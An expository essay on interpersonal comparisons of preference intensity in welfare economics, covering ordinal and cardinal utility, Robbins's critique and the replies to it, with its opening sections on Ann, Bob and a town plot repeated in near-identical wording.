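# Interpersonal comparison of preference intensity and the critique of cardinal utility in welfare economics

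## What it means to say that one person cares more than another

An interpersonal comparison of preference intensity compares how strongly one person wants an outcome with how strongly someone else wants a different one. Parents make such comparisons when they pick a film for two children, and governments make them when they route a road past some people's homes to make travel easier for others. Welfare economics judges policies by their effect on people's well-being, and many of its early writers treated utility, the satisfaction a person gets from something, as a quantity that one could in principle add up across a population. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that nobody can observe another person's mind well enough to compare that person's satisfaction with their own, and most economists came to agree. Since then the standard theory has mainly used the order in which people rank outcomes,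 without measuring how strongly they prefer one to another.

The difficulty remained because most public decisions leave some people better off and others worse off. Economists and voting theorists have kept proposing ways to measure who cares more, using gambles, surveys, money and budgets of votes.

### Three claims about Ann and Bob

A town council owns an empty plot that could become a park, a playground or a car park. Ann and Bob live next to it. A councillor might say any of the following about them:

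- Ann prefers the park to the playground, and the playground to the car park.
- Ann's preference for the playground over the car park is stronger than her preference for the park over the playground.
- Ann's preference for the park over the car park is stronger than Bob's preference for the car park over the park.

To record Ann's ranking, the councillor needs only numbers that are higher for the options Ann likes more. The councillor could give the park 3, the playground 2 and the car park 1, or could just as well use 100, 2 and 1. Economists call numbers of this kind ordinal utility. Changing them loses no information as long as the order stays the same.

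An ordinal scale records only order, so strictly speaking, averages have no place on it, as Stevens (1946) pointed out in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry gives an example. Suppose two options have ordinal utilities of 2 and 4, and another two have 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first pair looks better on average. Replacing 5 with 10 is legitimate because the order stays the same, but the averages become 3 and 5. The second pair now looks better, so the comparison depended only on the choice of labels.

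Saying that one of Ann's preferences is stronger than another requires ranking the gaps between options as well as the options themselves. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, give the example of someone who prefers hot chocolate to coffee more intensely than he prefers tea to herbal tea. Such comparisons are usually represented with cardinal utility, meaning numbers whose differences, as well as their order, carry information.

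Temperature works the same way. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice as big as a rise from 20 to 25. In Fahrenheit, the rises are 18 degrees (50 to 68) and 9 degrees (68 to 77), so the first is still twice the second. But the claim that 20 degrees Celsius is "twice as hot" as 10 does not hold in Fahrenheit, since 68 is not twice 50. The two scales have different zero points and degree sizes, both of which are set by convention.

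Ann's cardinal utilities might be 1 for the park, 0.75 for the playground and 0 for the car park. Multiplying each by 4 and adding 1 gives 5, 4 and 1. In both versions, the gap between the car park and the playground is three times the gap between the playground and the park. If *u* represents Ann's preferences, then so does *au* + *b*, for any *b* and any positive *a*. The choice of *b* sets the zero of her scale and the choice of *a* sets its unit, and both choices are arbitrary.

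Ann might simply report the sizes of her gaps, though some economists distrust introspection. Baccelli and Mongin describe another method, from the philosopher Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet. Suppose a woman who owns a toaster and a floor waxer can make only one trade, either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she would rather trade the toaster, that improvement is the larger one for her. The method is less reliable when both trades are for the worse, because an experimenter then has to force the choice, and Baccelli and Mongin think forced choices are weaker evidence. Still, the method has some promise, and it involves only the woman herself.

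Even complete cardinal utilities for Ann and Bob would not show the councillor which of them cares more. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, considers two people whose scales both run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, and who both score some option at 0.5. All their choices are consistent with one of them preferring the top option ten times as intensely as the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory makes the same point with two travellers who rank three holiday destinations in the same order, with the same relative gaps between them. One may still regard the best of the three as a dream come true while the other finds it merely the least bad.

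Comparing the strength of Ann's and Bob's preferences is like comparing readings from two home-made thermometers, each with degrees of a size its maker chose. We can compare the thermometers by putting both in the same water and seeing how far each one rises, but nobody can do the same with preferences. The problem remains even without cardinal numbers. *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) assumes only that each person can rank the strengths of their own preferences, and using those rankings to settle a conflict still requires some further basis for comparing one person with another.

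### Adding up a park and a car park

The council now chooses between only the park and the car park, by adding Ann's and Bob's ratings. Ann rates the park 1 and the car park 0. Bob rates the park 0 and the car park 2.

| | Park | Car park |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 |
| Ann, numbers times 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Bob, unchanged | 0 | 2 |
| New sum | 5 | 2 |

The car park wins by 2 to 1. If we multiply Ann's numbers by 5, the park wins by 5 to 2. Yet by the argument above, this changes nothing about Ann, because her ranking is the same and, if the playground were back on the list, the gaps between her numbers would keep the same proportions.

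Bob's 2 was larger than Ann's 1, but that does not show he cared more, because whoever wrote down his numbers chose the 2, and a 1 or a 200 would have described him just as well. Giving everyone equal weight does not settle the question either, because the result depends on which numbers are weighted. With Bob's number at 2, equal weighting gives the car park if Ann's number is 1 and the park if it is 5, and each rule treats the two of them equally by its own standard.

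A utilitarian sum over several people is Σ αᵢ*uᵢ*, where *uᵢ* is person *i*'s utility and αᵢ is the weight on it. With the original numbers, the park beats the car park exactly when Ann's weight is more than twice Bob's. Multiplying Ann's utilities by 5 has the same effect on the sum as multiplying her weight by 5, so choosing the unit for her utility amounts to choosing her weight. Facts about each person's preferences taken separately cannot fix the ratio between their weights.

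Yet people seem to compare the strength of their preferences in everyday life. Rossi takes an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which two children, Adam and Eve, must share one can of soup. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive. Eve moderately likes tomato soup and is indifferent to clam chowder. They agree on the chowder because both accept that Adam's preference is stronger.

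Rossi finds this weak evidence. The lunch shows only that people believe they can compare strengths of preference, and they could all be wrong. Inferring a comparison from Adam's grimaces requires a principle such as "people who are alike in all observable respects feel alike", which the grimaces cannot establish.

List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, accepts that the evidence does not settle such comparisons but denies that they are therefore impossible. In many fields the evidence fits several rival theories, and people still have grounds for choosing among them. Here, he suggests, one could assume a fixed link between utility and something observable, or attach moral significance to certain states of affairs. This seems to me the more careful reading of the Ann and Bob case.

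## What it means to say that one person cares more than another

An interpersonal comparison of preference intensity compares how strongly one person wants an outcome with how strongly someone else wants a different one. Parents make such comparisons when they pick a film for two children. Governments make them too, usually implicitly, when they run a road past some people's bedrooms for the convenience of others. Welfare economics judges policies by their effects on people's well-being, and many of its early writers treated utility, the satisfaction a person gets from something, as a quantity that could in principle be added up across a population. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that nobody can observe another person's mind well enough to measure that person's satisfaction against their own, and most economists came to agree. Since then the standard theory has worked mainly with preferences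 that rank outcomes without measuring how strongly a person prefers one to another.

The difficulty persisted because most public decisions leave some people better off and others worse off. Economists and voting theorists have kept proposing ways to measure who cares more, using gambles, surveys, money and budgets of votes. A small example shows what these methods need to supply.

### Three claims about Ann and Bob

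A town council owns an empty plot that could become a park, a playground or a car park. Ann and Bob live next to it. A councillor might say any of the following about them:

- Ann prefers the park to the playground, and the playground to the car park.
- Ann's preference for the playground over the car park is stronger than her preference for the park over the playground.
- Ann's preference for the park over the car park is stronger than Bob's preference for the car park over the park.

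To record Ann's ranking, the councillor only needs to give higher numbers to the options Ann likes more. Scores of 3 for the park, 2 for the playground and 1 for the car park would work, and so would 100, 2 and 1. Economists call numbers of this kind ordinal utility. Changing them loses no information as long as their order stays the same.

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) points out that, strictly speaking, averages should not be used with an ordinal scale, because its numbers can be changed in any way that preserves their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry illustrates the problem. Suppose two options have ordinal utilities of 2 and 4, and another two have 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first pair looks better. Replacing 5 with 10 preserves the order, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second pair now looks better.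 The result depends only on which numbers are used as labels.

Saying that one of Ann's preferences is stronger than another means ranking the gaps between options as well as the options themselves. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) gives the example of someone who prefers hot chocolate to coffee more intensely than he prefers tea to herbal tea. Such comparisons are usually represented with cardinal utility, meaning numbers whose differences carry information as well as their order.

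Temperature works the same way. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice as big as a rise from 20 to 25. In Fahrenheit, those rises are from 50 to 68 and from 68 to 77, or 18 degrees and 9, so the first is still twice the second. But the claim that 20 degrees Celsius is "twice as hot" as 10 does not hold in Fahrenheit, since 68 is not twice 50. The zero point and the size of a degree are conventions that differ between the two scales.

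Ann's cardinal utilities might be 1 for the park, 0.75 for the playground and 0 for the car park. Multiplying each by 4 and adding 1 gives 5, 4 and 1. In both versions, the gap between the car park and the playground is three times the gap between the playground and the park. In general, if *u* represents Ann's preferences, then so does *au* + *b*, for any *b* and any positive *a*. Changing *b* moves her zero and changing *a* changes her unit, so both the zero and the unit are arbitrary.

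Ann might report the sizes of her gaps, though many economists have distrusted introspection. Baccelli and Mongin describe another method, which the philosopher Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed in 1955. An experimenter lets a woman who owns a toaster and a floor waxer make only one of two trades: the toaster for a waffle iron, or the waxer for a blender. If she would rather trade the toaster, that improvement is the larger one for her. When both trades are for the worse, the experimenter has to force the choice, and Baccelli and Mongin think such choices are less secure evidence. Still, the method has some promise, and it involves only the woman herself.

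Even complete cardinal utilities for Ann and Bob would not show the councillor which of them cares more. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, considers two people whose scales both run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, and who both score some option at 0.5. Their choices are all consistent with one of them preferring the top option ten times as intensely as the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory makes the same point with two travellers who rank three holiday destinations in the same order and agree on the relative size of the gaps. One may still regard the best of the three as a dream come true while the other finds it merely the least bad.

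Measuring Ann's and Bob's preferences is like using two home-made thermometers, each with degrees of a size its maker chose. Thermometers can be compared by putting both in the same water, warming it, and seeing how far each one rises, but there is no equivalent test for preferences. The problem remains even without cardinal numbers. *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) does not use them and assumes only that each person can rank the strengths of their own preferences. Using those rankings to settle a conflict still requires some further basis for comparing one person with another.

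### Adding up a park and a car park

Without the playground, the council chooses between the park and the car park by adding up Ann's and Bob's ratings. Ann rates the park 1 and the car park 0. Bob rates the park 0 and the car park 2.

| | Park | Car park |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 |
| Ann, numbers times 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Bob, unchanged | 0 | 2 |
| New sum | 5 | 2 |

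The car park wins by 2 to 1. Multiplying Ann's numbers by 5 makes the park win by 5 to 2, but by the argument above this changes nothing about Ann. She has the same ranking, and if the playground were back on the list, the gaps between her numbers would have the same proportions.

Whoever wrote down Bob's numbers chose the 2, and a 1 or a 200 would have described him just as well, so the fact that his 2 is larger than Ann's 1 doesn't show that he cares more. Giving everyone equal weight doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which numbers are used. If Bob has a 2, equal weight gives the car park when Ann has a 1 and the park when she has a 5.

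A weighted sum of several people's utilities is Σ αᵢ*uᵢ*, where *uᵢ* is person *i*'s utility and αᵢ is the weight on it. With the original numbers, the park beats the car park exactly when Ann's weight is more than twice Bob's. Multiplying Ann's utilities by 5 has the same effect as multiplying her weight by 5, so choosing her unit amounts to choosing her weight. Facts about Ann's preferences and facts about Bob's, each taken separately, cannot fix the ratio between their weights.

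People seem to compare the strength of their preferences in everyday life. Rossi takes an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which two children, Adam and Eve, must agree on one can of soup. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive. Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and has no strong feelings about clam chowder. They choose the chowder because both accept that Adam's preference is stronger.

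Rossi does not find this evidence convincing. The lunch shows that people *believe* they can compare strengths of preference, but they could all be wrong. Drawing a comparison from Adam's grimaces requires a principle such as "people who are alike in all observable respects feel alike", which the grimaces cannot establish. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, agrees that the evidence does not settle such comparisons but denies that this makes them impossible. He suggests that one could assume a fixed link between utility and something observable, or attach moral significance to certain states of affairs. Either would supply the missing weights, but neither can be inferred from Ann's or Bob's choices, so anyone who uses one needs to argue for it.

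### Who gains more, and who is worse off

Adding people's utilities, as utilitarianism does, requires unit comparability, meaning that a gain to Ann and a loss to Bob can be measured in the same unit. Judging whether Ann is better or worse off than Bob requires level comparability. Maximin relies on such judgments because it ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry treats maximin as a version of John Rawls's difference principle, though Rawls was concerned with primary goods, such as income and liberties, rather than welfare. Baccelli (2022) notes in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* that without interpersonal comparisons, maximin could not identify the worst-off, and utilitarians could make no sense of the idea that some people's gains outweigh other people's losses.

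The park example shows how much these differ. Ann again has 1 with the park and 0 with the car park, while Bob has 0 and 2. If their units match but their zeros are arbitrary, we can add 1 to both of Bob's numbers, giving him 1 with the park and 3 with the car park. The car park's total is still higher by one, but the lowest number is now 1 with the park and 0 with the car park, so maximin picks the park. If we instead add 1 to both of Ann's numbers, giving her 2 and 1, the car park's total is still higher by one, but maximin now picks the car park.

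Conversely, a person can know who is worse off without knowing whose loss is larger. Suppose Ann's welfare is 9 with the park and 1 with the car park, Bob's is 16 with the park and 25 with the car park, and only the order of these four numbers means anything. The car park has the larger total, 26 to 25. Taking the square root of every number keeps them in the same order but gives the park the larger total, 7 to 6. Maximin picks the park both times, because Ann is worse off than Bob in every case and does better with the park. Amartya Sen later turned the distinction between these kinds of comparison into formal conditions on what a social ranking may depend on.

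### Preference, welfare and willingness to pay

The word "utility" is used for three things that can vary separately, without distinguishing them. Strength of preference is how much more a person wants one outcome than another. Welfare is how well that person's life goes. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get the outcome they prefer.

Suppose Ann badly wants the park for the sake of the local children, but is about to move to another city. Her preference is strong, though her own welfare is hardly at stake. Suppose Bob strongly wants the car park because he thinks it will bring customers to his shop, when in fact it will bring a competitor and hurt him. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, use preferences that are not self-interested and preferences that rest on false beliefs to argue against the assumption that satisfying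 people's preferences is the same as making them better off. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, holds that the two differ even when preferences are informed and rational. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports the opposing view that welfare consists in the satisfaction of a person's informed preferences.

The dispute matters for comparison because strength of preference and welfare are different things. A strength of preference always lies between two outcomes, so comparing strengths naturally involves differences and units. "Who is worse off?" is a question about welfare, and some notions of welfare are much easier to compare than others. Anyone can check whether Ann has a lower income than Bob or less access to a doctor, but, as List remarks, a comparison of incomes may not be the morally relevant one.

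Willingness to pay is also an unreliable measure of how much more one person cares than another, because it depends on wealth as well as strength of preference. If Bob would pay 200 dollars for the car park and Ann 40 for the park, the difference may only mean that Bob is richer. Sunstein (2007), in *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare*, states the standard worry that an extra dollar is worth more to the poor than to the wealthy. The law article *Willingness to Pay* accordingly treats the amounts as relevant, for anyone who cares about welfare, only as a proxy for preferences or utilities. Sunstein's premise is very plausible, but it is itself an interpersonal comparison, so a person who rejects all such comparisons cannot use it to correct Bob's 200 dollars. Money is better evidence when comparing one person's own preferences. If Ann would pay 30 dollars to turn the car park into a playground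 and only 10 to turn the playground into a park, that is decent evidence that the first change matters more to her.

### What a majority vote leaves out

Most communities don't try to compare how much people care, and vote instead. A ballot between two options records which one each voter prefers, but not how strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice calls it plausible to ignore strength of preference in voting, since it is often impossible to get more than rankings from voters. The drawback is that a majority's mild preference can defeat a minority's strong one. Suppose 51 of 100 residents want a car park because it would save them a two-minute walk, while the other 49 would lose the only green space they can reach. The car park wins 51 to 49, and it would win by the same margin if the 51 were desperate for it and the 49 barely minded.

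Most people will feel that the vote gave the wrong result. To justify that, they must hold that 49 large losses outweigh 51 small gains, which is a comparison between people and needs a common unit. If each gain counts as 1 and each loss as 10, the losses total 490 and the gains 51. If the numbers of the 51 are then multiplied by ten, as Ann's were, the gains total 510 and outweigh the losses. Quadratic voting, under which casting *v* votes costs *v*² units of money or credits, tries to derive a common unit from what people are willing to spend. This works only to the extent that a dollar, or a credit, is worth the same to each of them.

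## Why economists rejected cardinal and comparable utility

Many nineteenth-century economists took utility to be a quantity of satisfaction, measured in the same unit for everyone, so they thought Ann's could be added to Bob's just as their weights could. Jeremy Bentham, who founded utilitarianism, held that the richer of two people is happier, but by less than the gap in their wealth would suggest. *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Drakopoulos, 1989) traces the idea from Bentham to Alfred Marshall, who thought a pound gave an ordinary poor man far more satisfaction than it gave an ordinary rich man. Arthur Cecil Pigou then made the idea a foundation of welfare economics. He argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that moving income from a rich man to a poor man of similar temperament raises total satisfaction, because it meets more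 intense wants at the expense of less intense ones.

### The argument for transfers

Suppose Bob earns 100,000 dollars a year, Ann earns 10,000, and each person's utility is the natural logarithm of their income, a common textbook choice under which every extra dollar adds less than the one before. If the government takes 1,000 dollars from Bob and gives it to Ann, Bob's utility falls by about 0.010 and Ann's rises by about 0.095. Total utility rises by about 0.085, and further transfers would keep raising it until the two incomes were equal.

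The argument needs five premises:

1. The sizes of a person's gains in utility mean something, and they shrink as income rises.
2. There is one unit for both Ann's gain and Bob's loss.
3. Ann and Bob would get about the same satisfaction from the same income.
4. The transfer does not reduce total income much, for instance by discouraging work.
5. A larger total of utility is a good reason for making the transfer.

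Someone can accept most of these and still reject the conclusion. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth accepted that extra income brings less and less pleasure, and insisted that comparisons between people "can no longer be shirked" by anyone who wants a systematic morality. But he thought some people had a greater capacity for happiness than others, so he did not infer that equal incomes would produce the largest total. In the example above, if Bob gets ten times as much utility as Ann from any given income, he loses 0.101 and she still gains 0.095, so the transfer lowers the total.

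In 1871, William Stanley Jevons built his theory of value on pleasure, which he treated as a quantity within one mind, but he saw no way to compare it between minds. He wrote that one person might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, and that if the ratio were the same for every feeling, nobody could ever discover the difference.

### Demand theory without quantities of utility

Economists had used utility mainly to explain what people buy. Around 1900, Vilfredo Pareto began to suspect that they could do this without knowing how much utility people got. He replaced utility with index numbers that only had to rise whenever a person moved to something they preferred. In 1934, John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rebuilt demand theory on indifference curves, each of which joins all the combinations of goods that a person likes equally well.

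Say Ann spends 12 dollars a week on bread at 2 dollars a loaf and coffee at 1 dollar a cup. The slope of her indifference curve at any point is the most coffee she would give up for a little more bread, in cups per loaf. Suppose this rate always equals her cups divided by her loaves. She does best where it equals the market rate of two cups per loaf, since otherwise she could gain by shifting her spending. So she buys 3 loaves and 6 cups. If bread falls to 1 dollar, the market rate becomes one cup per loaf and she buys 6 of each. Repeating this for every price of bread gives her whole demand curve for it, without any measure of how much she enjoys it.

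We can still attach utility numbers to her curves, but many different sets of numbers will work. For *x* loaves and *y* cups, all three formulas below rank her options the same way.

| Utility formula | Extra utility from a little more bread | Cups she would give up per loaf | Loaves bought at 2 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| *xy* | *y* (constant as bread increases) | *y*/*x* | 3 |
| ln *x* + ln *y* | 1/*x* (falling) | *y*/*x* | 3 |
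| (*xy*)² | 2*xy*² (rising) | *y*/*x* | 3 |

Changing the formula multiplies the extra utility of bread and the extra utility of coffee by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Everything we can observe in Ann's shopping is therefore the same in all three rows. Whether her marginal utility of bread falls, stays constant or rises depends only on the formula.

If a person's utility is only a ranking, then the first premise of the argument for transfers, that an extra dollar adds less utility when you are richer, is not a fact about that person. The functions ln *m*, *m* and *m*² all rank incomes from low to high, but only under ln *m* does an extra dollar add less as income rises.

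Hicks and Allen showed only that demand theory can do without cardinal utility. The claim that cardinal utility does not exist needs a further argument. Ng (1997), in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, accepts the first claim and rejects the second. He compares the stricter ordinalists to someone who tells him to shave off his moustache because he doesn't need it for eating. Choices about risk, population and the distribution of income may require more information than ordinary consumer choices.

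He also offers a test in which you prefer your present situation to the same situation plus an ant bite, and prefer the ant bite to being thrown into a pool of sulphuric acid. A strict ordinalist cannot say that your first preference is weaker than your second. It is very hard to believe that this comparison is meaningless, and most people who accept it will accept that the strengths of one person's preferences can be compared, at least roughly. In the 1940s, economists also found a more precise way to recover cardinal utility, from choices between gambles.

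### Robbins's test

The other attack, on the common unit, came from Robbins (1932) in the last chapter of his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. He first set out the argument for transfers. The more we have of anything, the less we value another unit of it, so the more income we have, the less we value additional income. A rich man's marginal utility of income is therefore lower than a poor man's, so transfers from rich to poor raise total utility and are "economically justified". Robbins thought this argument looked overwhelmingly plausible but failed when it moved from comparing one person's marginal utility at different incomes to comparing the marginal utilities of two people.

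Robbins argued that economics starts from how one person ranks the uses of scarce means. A buyer can compare a sixpenny loaf with whatever else sixpence would buy, and an economist can compare the buyer's order of preference with the baker's. These rankings are enough to explain why the two trade, so the economist doesn't need to compare the satisfaction the buyer gets from spending the sixpence with the satisfaction the baker gets from receiving it.

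Robbins compared two kinds of disagreement, one about a person's preferences and one about which of two people is more satisfied. Suppose you and I disagree about whether a man, A, prefers one good to another at certain prices. We can ask him, or offer him both goods and watch what he chooses. Now suppose we disagree about whether A, on 1,000 pounds a year, gets more satisfaction than B, on 2,000. If we ask them, each may claim to get more than the other from his last pound. A blood test would measure the state of their blood, not their satisfaction. Introspection does not help either, because neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins concluded that different people's satisfactions cannot be compared, and that such a comparison has "no place in pure science".

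Robbins knew that people constantly compare one another's satisfaction, but he thought they relied on conventions that differ from place to place. Western democracies assume for tax purposes that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, much as courts assume that people are equally responsible for their actions. But if a visitor from another civilisation told us that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, we could call the view hateful but could not refute it.

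In the same chapter, Robbins separately objected to the fifth premise. Even if we could prove that a policy increased total satisfaction, he wrote, it would not follow that anyone ought to carry it out. This objection would hold even if we could measure satisfaction perfectly.

The appeal to varying conventions is the weakest part of the case. People have held very different views about the age of the earth, but nobody infers that its age is a convention. The testing argument is much stronger, because no observation could count against the visitor's claim if the difference were uniform, as Jevons described. Its weak point is the assumption that only a direct test will do, which Robbins's critics concentrated on.

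Robbins revised the chapter in 1935. In the first edition he had said that in our hearts we do not believe that people are equally capable of satisfaction. By his own argument, nobody could have evidence for or against that belief. In the second edition he wrote instead that we do not regard different people's satisfactions as equally valuable, which is a value judgement and therefore consistent with the rest of the chapter. He also softened his verdict on the theory of public finance. In 1932 he had written that the part dealing with "social utility" "goes by the board", but in 1935 he wrote only that it must "assume a different significance".

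### Why one attack does not imply the other

The objection to cardinal utility was separate from the objection to interpersonal comparison, though accounts of the period often treat the second as a consequence of the first. Jevons rejected interpersonal comparison sixty years before Hicks and Allen wrote, while still treating pleasure as a quantity. Robbins's question would be just as hard if Ann and Bob each had a complete cardinal scale.

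It is also possible to give up quantities of welfare and still compare people's welfare levels. Taking square roots of Ann's and Bob's welfare numbers changed which option had the larger total, but not who was worse off. A strict ordinalist can therefore consistently help the worst-off, but cannot add gains and losses. Pigou's argument depended on that addition, so rejecting either cardinality or comparability was enough to block it.

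Robbins's objection depended little on the ordinalist one, as his revisions show. In 1932 he wrote that the law of diminishing marginal utility does not justify the inference that transfers to the poor increase total satisfaction. In 1935, after Hicks had suggested a new name for the law, Robbins rewrote the sentence in terms of the curvature of indifference curves but kept the same conclusion.

### What Robbins allowed economists to do

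Robbins is known for having banned interpersonal comparisons from economics, a reputation that surprised him. After Roy Harrod, an Oxford economist, reopened the question in 1938, Robbins replied that year in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* and called the practical implications of their differences "very slender". Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* reproduces the main passages. The article's publisher, the Mises Institute, has no obvious motive for making Robbins look milder than he was, because it promotes the Austrian school of economics, whose leading figures did reject such comparisons as illegitimate.

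He described his own politics there as "provisional utilitarianism", and said that political calculations which do not treat people as equal are, in most cases, "morally revolting". He did not object to Pigou's wish to tax the rich, but he wanted economists to state their assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, under which the transfer increases social welfare. He thought economists should make such assumptions and work out what follows from them, as long as they recognised that the justification was "more ethical than scientific".

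Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, points to a passage in the *Essay* where Robbins compared economists to botanists, whose science is not aesthetics but who may still have views on how gardens should be laid out. Colander, in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, argues that Robbins meant policy to belong to a branch called political economy, which had to include value judgements, and that later economists lost this part of his message.

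Others made the stronger claim that comparisons have no meaning. Pareto called a sum of different people's satisfactions "an expression which has no meaning", although he assumed the problem solved when he discussed distribution in a collectivist society. Kenneth Arrow used similar words in his 1951 book, which founded modern social choice theory. By 1971 a standard microeconomics textbook stated flatly that interpersonal comparisons of utility are not possible.

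Recent historians disagree about how far Robbins was a positivist, meaning someone who models all knowledge on the physical sciences and excludes whatever observation cannot check. Drakopoulos (2022), in *Value Judgements, Positivism and Utility Comparisons in Economics*, presents him as the culmination of a positivist movement that included Pareto and Irving Fisher, and says that he called utility comparisons a value judgement and "thus scientifically meaningless". This reading has some support, since Scarantino quotes Robbins in 1934 saying that scientific method must leave out anything that cannot be directly observed, and the *Essay* calls comparisons normative.

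But "meaningless" goes beyond what Robbins wrote, and the positivist label fits his method badly. He accepted introspection as evidence about a person's own preferences. He also thought economists should deduce their laws from simple facts of everyday experience, with statistics and experiments in a minor role. In 1971 he said that he would have written this part of the book very differently if he had known Karl Popper's account of scientific method. It seems fairer to say that he set positivist limits on economics but used an older method within them.

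Scarantino adds that the early hostility to the *Essay* often did not come from misunderstanding alone. Many critics in the 1930s doubted that economists could or should keep values out of their science, and he thinks they found real weaknesses in Robbins's position.

Economists respected the boundary anyway. From 1939 Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor developed a "new" welfare economics that tried to judge policies without comparing people, by asking whether the winners could compensate the losers. Yet governments went on taxing the rich at higher rates, and Drakopoulos stresses that the standard theoretical defence of this still relies on comparisons. Much of the later theory relies on them too. James Mirrlees's influential model of the best income tax adds up comparable cardinal utilities, as Pigou would have done.

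### Inferring other people's minds

Ian Little, in *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950), answered Robbins by pointing to how we learn about other minds. We can't observe another person's pain directly, so we infer it from what they do, say and look like, and we treat the result as a belief about the world that may be true or false. Little argued that if we accept this for "she is in pain", we have no reason to call "she is in more pain than he is" a value judgement.

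This is a good reply to the claim that interpersonal comparisons are normative, and Ng makes the point more sharply. Judging that a policy will benefit one person more than it will harm another does not tell us whether to adopt it. For that we need a principle, such as maximising total welfare, and someone who wanted to minimise the total could accept the same judgement and draw the opposite conclusion. The comparison is therefore a judgement of fact, even if a subjective one. Robbins himself kept the question of what we ought to do separate, so he had little reason to resist this conclusion.

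Evidence from behaviour answers the testing argument less well. We can tell from behaviour that one person is in agony and another has a mild itch, but we cannot easily tell that one person's gain is 1.4 times another's. Behaviour also gives no evidence against Jevons's possibility that someone feels everything more strongly while behaving just like the rest of us.

John Harsanyi argued against that possibility in 1955. If two people behave alike in every relevant observable respect, he wrote, supposing a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis" and bad scientific method. People with similar preferences and similar expressive reactions should count as getting the same utility from similar situations. On this view, the visitor who claims ten times the satisfaction for his caste must give a reason. Without one, we may dismiss his claim as we would dismiss the claim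 that objects double in size whenever nobody is looking.

The principle works best for people who are alike, but public decisions usually involve people who differ. Adam and Eve, the two children choosing a can of soup, have different tastes and make different faces. To compare them, Harsanyi must assume that the same causes would produce the same feelings in anyone, so that a person with Adam's constitution and upbringing would feel about clams as Adam does. We could then ask people to rank combinations of a soup and a child's tastes, such as eating clam chowder with Adam's tastes and eating tomato soup with Eve's. As Rossi explains, this puts the children on one scale only if everyone ranks the combinations the same way, which is another assumption.

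Rossi also doubts that Harsanyi's principle tells us anything about the world. Simplicity is a good reason to use a theory, but perhaps not a reason to think it true. He adds that comparability contributes nothing to explanation. Adam grimaces because of how much he dislikes tomatoes relative to his other preferences, and saying that he dislikes them more than Eve does explains nothing further about either child.

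The first of these doubts is serious. The second seems too strong, because a psychologist who wanted to explain grimaces would look for one law linking strength of feeling to facial expression. A sceptic can match every observation only by giving each child a separate law. The shared law has fewer adjustable parts, which scientists ordinarily count in a theory's favour.

On List's account, evidence *determines* a theory if it logically implies that theory, and *underdetermines* it if it is consistent with both the theory and a rival. A question is *indeterminate* only if, in addition, no fact makes one of the rivals correct. Robbins's test shows only that the evidence underdetermines interpersonal comparisons, so it is still disputed whether there are facts that would settle them.

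List draws a parallel with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and with suitable adjustments elsewhere in the dictionary, both translations fit everything the speakers do. Translators still translate, guided by convention and simplicity, and nobody says translation is impossible.

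List's fixed link between utility and something observable requires a sign, such as facial expression or brain activity, and the assumption that utility produces that sign in the same way in everyone. If the sign shows how well off people are, we can say who is better off. If it shows how much they gain from a change, and we also know their choices between gambles, we can compare gains and losses, as the argument for transfers requires.

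The argument assumes that everyone converts utility into outward signs at the same rate. A sceptic can multiply one person's utilities by ten, divide that person's rate of conversion by ten, and fit the same faces and brain scans exactly. List thinks we may reject the sceptic's version on grounds of parsimony, as translators reject "undetached rabbit part". However, his case is idealised, with far richer evidence than anybody has, and he does not claim that a suitable sign exists.

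Ng is the most confident of Robbins's opponents. He holds that people ultimately want happiness, defined as enjoyment minus suffering, and that it is a quantity with a natural zero where a person neither enjoys nor suffers. Since minds depend on brains, he thinks comparisons between them must be possible in principle, and he has proposed a unit based on the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. We often cannot tell how happy something will make us, but we also find it hard to judge which of two differently shaped containers holds more water, and volume is still measurable.

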